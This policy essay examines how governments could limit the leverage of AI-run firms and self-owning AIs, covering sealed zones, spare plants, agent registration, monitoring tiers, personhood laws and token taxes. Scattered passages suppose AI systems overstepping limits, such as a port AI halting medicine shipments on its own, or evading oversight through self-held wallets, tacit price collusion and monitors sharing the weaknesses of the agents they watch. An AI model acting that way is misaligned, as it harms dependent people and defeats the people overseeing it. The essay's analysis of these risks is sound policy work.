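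Governments can also waive the rules that keep two systems apart when those rules get in the way. When HSBC's ring-fenced bank rescued the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the government exempted it from some of the ring-fencing rules. This may well have been sensible, since the alternative was a bank failure. But a government whose hospitals needed something from an AI market would face similar pressure to let it through unchecked.

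### Jobs for people and places for AI

Some kinds of work could be closed to AI. *The Agent Economy* proposes "human-only" service zones to limit job losses, but does not specify which services they would cover or how to enforce them. Tomašev and colleagues think people may always need to make the decisions in some fields, because of culture, risk or preference.

AI could still do much of the work out of sight. A human lawyer might read an AI-written argument aloud in court. The rule is easier to enforce for a nurse at a bedside than for an accountant who sends in a finished report. Customers may also help evade it if the human service costs five times as much.

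A country that wants to be able to stop trading would need to reserve for people the jobs they would have to do as soon as trade stopped. These are not always the jobs people most enjoy or most want other people to do. A country might want human novelists more than human pharmaceutical chemists, but it could go much longer without new novels than without antibiotics.

A government could instead confine AI-governed firms to a special zone, such as a port or an industrial district. The closest proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is a set of supervised trials in which agents might run a campus electricity grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. They would also let the rules vary by sector, so agents for high-risk work might have to start in a sealed market while others might not.

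Inspectors at the edge of a zone can check physical goods, but software and designs can leave over the internet. Firms in the zone could also buy companies outside it and then ask for the zone's rules to apply there. If the zone kept expanding, it could become like Carvalho's scenario, in which a separately regulated AI economy absorbs much of the energy and logistics industries. A small trial might reveal faulty agents but would reveal little about leverage, because a city with only 20 AI-run vans can easily do without them.

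### When everyone withdraws

All of these barriers reduce the gains from trade. Clayton and colleagues show in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that the losses can grow when each country protects itself without regard for the others. Their model is about powerful states, but an AI supplier that many countries relied on could create the same problem.

In the basic version, one powerful country offers a financial service, such as a payment system, that becomes more useful as more countries join. Each of the other countries has its own system, which works better the more its banks use it. Governments first decide how much to tax or subsidise each system. The powerful country then tells foreign banks what they must pay or do to keep using its service, and cuts off any bank that refuses.

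Suppose a country would earn 100 a year if it used only its own system, and 150 if it also used the foreign one. But once its banks switched, its own system would decay, and the country would earn only 80 if it went back. The foreign supplier could then demand 70, which would leave the country with 80, the same as if it refused. A government that expects this will ban the foreign system from the start and keep its 100.

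| What happens | What the country keeps | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| The country bans the foreign system | 100 | 0 |
| It joins, and the supplier takes all it can | 80 | 70 |
| It joins, and the supplier has promised to take no more than a fifth | 120 | 30 |

Clayton and colleagues find that every country in their basic model bans the foreign system, which leaves the powerful country with no power. Every country would be better off if none could coerce another and none needed protection. But if the powerful country makes a binding promise to limit its demands, as in the bottom row, both sides do better than under a ban.

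One country's withdrawal can also push others out, in what they call a "fragmentation doom loop". Suppose ten countries have joined on the terms in the bottom row, and the 150 falls by 8 for each country that leaves. If three leave, the others still keep 101 each and should stay, since their own systems would give them only 100. But if four leave out of fear, the other six keep only 94 each and do better by leaving too, so all ten end up with 100 instead of 120.

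Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that a total ban is an extreme result. It depends partly on assuming that the powerful country can take everything above the outside option. In their more general model, countries still tend to reduce their reliance on whatever the powerful country controls, but they do not necessarily end it.

Countries don't need to withdraw from all trade, since a supplier's power comes mainly from the inputs it almost entirely controls. Clayton and colleagues find, for example, that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of a country's foreign-controlled financial services. A government worried about AI suppliers could leave most trade alone and look for the few services it could get nowhere else.

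### Paying to be able to stop

The town that buys its antibiotics from an AI-run producer could apply this by keeping its own plant in working order. Suppose keeping the plant staffed and ready costs $150,000 a year. For the last column of the table, we again assume that the two sides bargain until they gain equally from trade.

| What the town does | Yearly cost compared with trading freely | Loss if trade stops for a year | What the producer could demand each year |
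|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys from the producer | $400,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Buys, and lets its plant close | Nothing | $1.9 million, and three months without antibiotics | $800,000 |
| Buys, and keeps its plant ready | $150,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |

The spare plant costs much less than refusing to trade, and it removes most of the producer's leverage. It pays for itself if the producer would otherwise use that leverage in more than one year in five, even if trade never stops. If the producer would never use it and would never fail to deliver, the town wastes $150,000 a year. The town can't know this in advance, and the producer may have behaved well so far only because the town used to have a plant.

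Ten towns could share the cost of one spare plant, which would work well unless the producer cut off all ten at once. Separate plants would be safer but cost ten times as much, and each town might hope its neighbours would pay.

A spare plant would not stop influence from spreading in other ways. The producer would still be the town's largest taxpayer, and councillors might still hesitate to upset it. To avoid that, the town would have to limit the producer's share of its economy, and so give up more of the gains from trade.

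Using a barrier also does more economic damage as the AI economy grows. Tomašev and colleagues note that how well an agent economy can be sealed off depends partly on its share of all economic activity. If 2% of a country's trade passes through agent markets, the government can block that trade for a week and most people will hardly notice. If 60% does, blocking it would shut down most of the country's own economy, and both sides would know that the government was unlikely to do it.

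## Which rules could limit leverage while trade goes on?

If a country can't afford to shut out AI-run markets, it needs rules that limit leverage while it keeps trading with them. Hardly any country has written such rules for AI-governed firms. But laws for banks, stock exchanges and foreign investors already do some of what the proposed rules would do, and they give some idea of how those rules could fail.

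### Finding somebody to sue

Suppose an AI agent sells the town's pharmacy 500 packs of fake antibiotics and disappears. The pharmacist needs to know which agent it was, who was behind it and whether they can pay.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent digital identifier with cryptographic keys for signing its deals. Other parties could add signed certificates. For example, a marketplace might confirm that an agent had delivered 2,000 orders. A buyer could check the signature instantly but would still have to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that broke the rules, and the law might ban deals with unregistered agents.

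Finance already has a version of this. Since 2018, European exchanges have had to make traders flag orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm and the person who initiated the order. An exchange can refuse an unmarked order, but an agent trading over the open internet faces no such check. Still, a ban on dealing with unregistered agents would also bind their trading partners, so an unregistered agent would struggle to buy anything from law-abiding sellers.

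Once the pharmacist has found the agent's owner, existing law may be enough. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Holding the owner liable fails if the owner has no money, and a fraudster could exploit this by paying somebody poor to register as the owner of a thousand agents.

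Finding the culprit is even harder when agents act together. Tomašev and colleagues list seven things that could go wrong, including a faulty model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and bad behaviour that arises only when agents interact. They propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. The idea draws on the philosopher Christian List, whom one of Tomašev's colleagues interviewed about swarms of AI agents (Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*). List argues that companies and states are best understood as agents with goals of their own.

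Unlike a company, a swarm of agents may have no address or bank account. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents with 1,000 different owners bid up the price of antibiotics overnight, and the town pays $200,000 too much. If each owner owes an equal share, the town would have to pursue every one of them for $200. If the town can collect the full amount from any one owner, it will choose the richest, who may have done nothing unusual. Compulsory insurance would avoid both problems, and insurers could charge more for agents with bad records.

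### Who watches the agents

Because people are too slow to supervise such markets directly, Tomašev and colleagues propose oversight in three tiers. Automated monitors would watch every deal, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Other automated systems would then temporarily freeze the account or payment while they gathered evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or serious cases. All three tiers would require a tamper-proof record of each agent's actions.

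False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a market handles 10 million deals a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. If the monitors catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly flag one honest deal in a thousand, they will flag 90 frauds and about 10,000 honest deals. More than 99% of the holds would fall on honest traders, some of whom might be waiting for medicine. The monitors could also share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, especially if they ran on the same model.

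Even perfect monitors would do little to limit leverage. In the example of the town and its medicines, every purchase was honest and lawful, but the town still came to depend on one supplier.

### Disputes between platforms

The pharmacist's agent and the seller's agent may also belong to different platforms, each with its own rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

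Some of these disputes would have no obvious wrongdoer. Baronchelli points out that people authorise their agents' bargains but not the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. He cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents based on language models. In a study by Baronchelli and others, a group of agents developed a strong shared preference that no single agent showed. An inspector could therefore examine each agent separately and find nothing wrong.

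Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as in markets, rather than give them to the single sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought would cure disorder. Baronchelli also asks whether someone harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.

Payment cards offer a partial model. If a shop never delivers, the customer's bank can take the money back from the shop's bank, because both banks have accepted the card network's rules. Agent platforms could join a similar scheme and leave deposits to cover claims against their agents. But whoever ran the scheme could shut a platform out, so it might become another of the chokepoints that Farrell and Newman describe. Baronchelli's division of powers would help. For example, one body could decide disputes and another hold the deposits, while courts could overrule both.

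The strongest platform would have the least reason to join, since its agents might do better without a referee. Governments would probably have to make joining a condition of doing business.

### Laws against AI personhood

AI systems are property under current law. Legal personhood would let an AI own things, make contracts and be sued in its own name, but some American states have ruled it out. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it.

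Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill to deny AI personhood in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor, Cody Maynard, comparing AI to a hammer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, many with almost identical wording. The sponsors' motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep people accountable for the harm AI does.

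Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, but it does not mention who may run a company. It therefore seems to allow an AI-run corporation, because the corporation would be the legal person and the AI only its manager. An Ohio bill would go further by denying AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

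None of these laws would stop an AI from owning itself in practice, because an agent that holds the only key to a wallet can spend the money without a legal right to it. A ban on personhood would also make such an agent harder to sue. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that the bans do little for accountability, because courts can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. It accepts that personhood could help AI systems accumulate resources, and advises lawmakers to wait.

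Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have contract rights for the sake of peace, but they would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy because these could upset the balance of power. For example, if people expected an AI to improve itself until it was much stronger than they were, they would have reason to take away its other rights before that happened.

Limits on copying AIs could also reduce leverage, because competing suppliers that ran copies of the same AI might all stop selling at once. But denying AIs a right to reproduce would not be enough to prevent copying. Somebody would also have to check what was running on the world's computers, including those that AIs owned.

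### Companies without people

Delaware and Argentina have moved in the opposite direction, though neither had passed a law when the reports below appeared. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. It could own property, take on debts and sue, but it could not engage in banking. A single member, a person or an organisation, would have to give it enough capital. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell its trading partners that it was part of a trial. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would end after 30 months.

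This is close to the supervised trials that Tomašev and colleagues recommend. The main weakness is that the member would not normally have to cover the company's debts. If a company with $1 million caused $10 million of harm, the victims could collect the other $9 million from the member only if the member had given the company too little capital, or had used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. Victims' protection therefore depends heavily on how much capital Delaware requires. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it.

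Argentina's government sent a more radical bill to Congress in May 2026. It would create "non-human corporations", which could own property and make contracts without human shareholders. Such a company would be the closest thing in law to a self-owning AI, because it would have nobody to pass its profits to.

Under the bill, even the most autonomous type of company would still need a human representative to sign certain documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The promoter's liability might not cover a debt the company ran up ten years later.

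President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run firms easier to regulate. Senator Daniel Bensusán objected that nobody would answer for the harm these firms did (La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026)). A Senate committee took up the bill again in August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). It had not become law by late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026)).

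If Argentina passed the bill, countries that disapproved might still find its companies hard to avoid, because countries usually recognise companies formed abroad. Utah's courts would have to decide whether a company with no people in it was an ordinary foreign company or an AI asking for recognition.

### Being able to change supplier

Competition law is the obvious tool against a supplier with too much power. In the European Union, a dominant business may not abuse its position, for example by refusing without good reason to supply a customer that has no alternative. EU courts count anything that engages in economic activity as a business, whatever its legal status. An AI could therefore qualify without being a legal person, though the European Commission would still need a legal person to fine.

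Competition law also has two relevant gaps. It allows a business to become dominant by being better and cheaper, as the town's drug supplier did. And its ban on cartels applies only if there is some form of agreement or coordination, so it may not cover algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high. Ohio is considering a ban on using AI to coordinate retail and rental prices among competitors, but that too might miss algorithms that arrive at high prices independently.

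Other rules apply to the buyer. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to consider how easily they could replace any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to have a plan for leaving it. If regulators designate a foreign supplier as critical, it must set up a subsidiary in the EU within a year, or banks there may no longer use it. Governments could apply the same rules to hospitals and water companies that rely on AI-run suppliers. The subsidiary requirement would give them a local company to take to court.

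Stockpiling laws are older. Members of the International Energy Agency that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Fewer laws preserve human skills, but some institutions do this for themselves. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

Any of these precautions could be in place on paper but not work in practice. A hospital might have an untested plan for leaving its supplier, or two suppliers that depend on the same data centre. Regulators could ask for a trial run of the plan, and could count suppliers that share a data centre as one.

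### Threats and takeovers

The EU also adopted a law against economic coercion, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in 2023, after China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. The law applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, usually for up to four months, and the member states then vote on whether the country's conduct is coercion. If talks fail, the EU can raise tariffs, restrict imports and exports, exclude companies from public contracts, limit investment or suspend some intellectual property rights.

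The EU law applies only if the threat comes from a country. If a foreign government told an AI-run port to stop shipping medicines, the EU could respond. If the port's AI decided this by itself, the law would not apply, however much damage the decision did. The procedure can also take about a year, so the EU might not respond until after the three months in which the town in the example would be without antibiotics.

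Tariffs might not deter an AI-run firm. They hurt a government because its companies lose sales and its voters lose jobs. A self-owning AI that mainly wanted computing power would care more about losing access to chips and electricity.

Investment screening could stop an AI-run firm from buying a power station or its last competitor. In the United States, a government committee reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security, and the president can block them. This review would not cover an AI-run company with American owners, because it is not a foreign buyer. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 covers buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and requires advance approval for many purchases in sensitive sectors such as energy. Neither country's screening would stop a firm from winning all the customers without buying anything.

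The next table is an inference from how these laws work, since no court has applied them to a self-owning AI.

| Rule | AI-run firm that people own | Self-owning AI that is not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | Only if a foreign state is behind the threat | Only if a foreign state is behind the threat |
| Investment screening | Yes in Britain; in the United States, only if the buyer is foreign | Perhaps, by stopping the human seller |
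| EU competition law | Yes | In principle, but there is nobody to fine |
| Required stockpiles and exit plans | Yes, because the buyer must comply | Yes, because the buyer must comply |
| Ban on dealing with unregistered agents | Yes | Yes, through the people who deal with it |

Rules for human buyers, sellers and banks have the widest reach, because nobody has to find the AI or prove what it is. They would become less useful if AI systems traded mostly with each other.

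### Taxing tokens

The same approach could work for taxes. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, collected through the companies whose computers run the models. At a rate of 10%, a family that used $20 of AI services a month would pay another $2 in tax. The money would go to the country where the family lived, even if the model ran abroad, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too.

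AI companies could cheat by reporting too few tokens, so the proposal includes up to three checks. The computing company would first try to verify the number without looking into the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, it would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that models running on their owner's computers are an unsolved problem. An AI that bought its own chips would pose the same problem.

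The tax would also apply only to final consumers. A drug company that spent $5 million on AI to run its plant would pay no tax on it, an exemption meant to avoid discouraging investment. But the tax would raise less if AI firms came to sell mostly to each other. A 10% tax would bring in 8% of the industry's sales if consumers bought 80% of all AI services, but only 0.5% if they bought 5%.

Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. They also discuss taxing computing operations instead of tokens, which could cover trade among AIs, but they consider this riskier for innovation.

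A supplier with enough leverage might get its tax back by demanding more. In the earlier example, the drug producer could demand $800,000 a year once the town's own plant had closed. If the town then taxed the producer $100,000 a year, a break in trade would cost the town $2 million instead of $1.9 million, and the producer $200,000 instead of $300,000. If they again bargained until they gained equally, the producer could demand $900,000, and the extra $100,000 would cancel out the tax.

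Real governments face this kind of pressure. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, and Canada then dropped the tax. A country could tax AI more safely if it first made sure it could replace its AI suppliers.

### A public share in AI

Taxes on AI also make the government depend on AI revenue, which may lead it to neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. A public fund could reduce that danger. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. If the oil ran out tomorrow, the government could keep spending roughly as much from the fund as before. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its own oil fund.

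A government could instead buy shares in AI companies, or in data centres and chip factories, and give every citizen a stake. This would spread the gains from AI beyond the people who already own shares. But it is a different kind of protection from Norway's, because the income would not survive a break with the AI companies. A fund could own both AI companies and other assets, so that people share in the growth of AI and keep some income after a break.

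Public ownership has political risks as well. A government that owned much of the AI industry would lose money whenever it restrained that industry. Governments can also change the rules. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Nobody could buy shares in an AI that owned itself, but a public fund could own the land and power stations the AI used and charge it rent.

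### Money in politics

The town's drug producer could try to defeat these rules by paying for election campaigns. An ordinary company with American owners may not give money directly to candidates for federal office, but a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets it spend as much as it likes on its own campaigning. It is unclear whether a company with no human members would have the same freedom.

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should have a right to make campaign contributions. One view is that political rights mostly move money from one group to another, so granting them to AIs would do little for peace. Another is that without such rights, governments could tax away everything AIs own, though foreign companies already operate without them.

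The rules for foreigners also suggest a workable limit. Foreign citizens may not spend money on American elections or take part in a company's decisions about election spending. Under a similar rule for AI, an AI-run firm could spend money on politics only if its human owners made the decision themselves. Firms without human owners could spend nothing on politics. The owners might approve whatever the AI suggested, but they would at least be answerable for the decision.

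This rule would not cover most of the influence the producer has from being important to the town. The producer could still publish studies, hire the mayor's former staff or let people know it was looking at sites in the next valley. The council would worry less about losing the producer if the town had several other large taxpayers.
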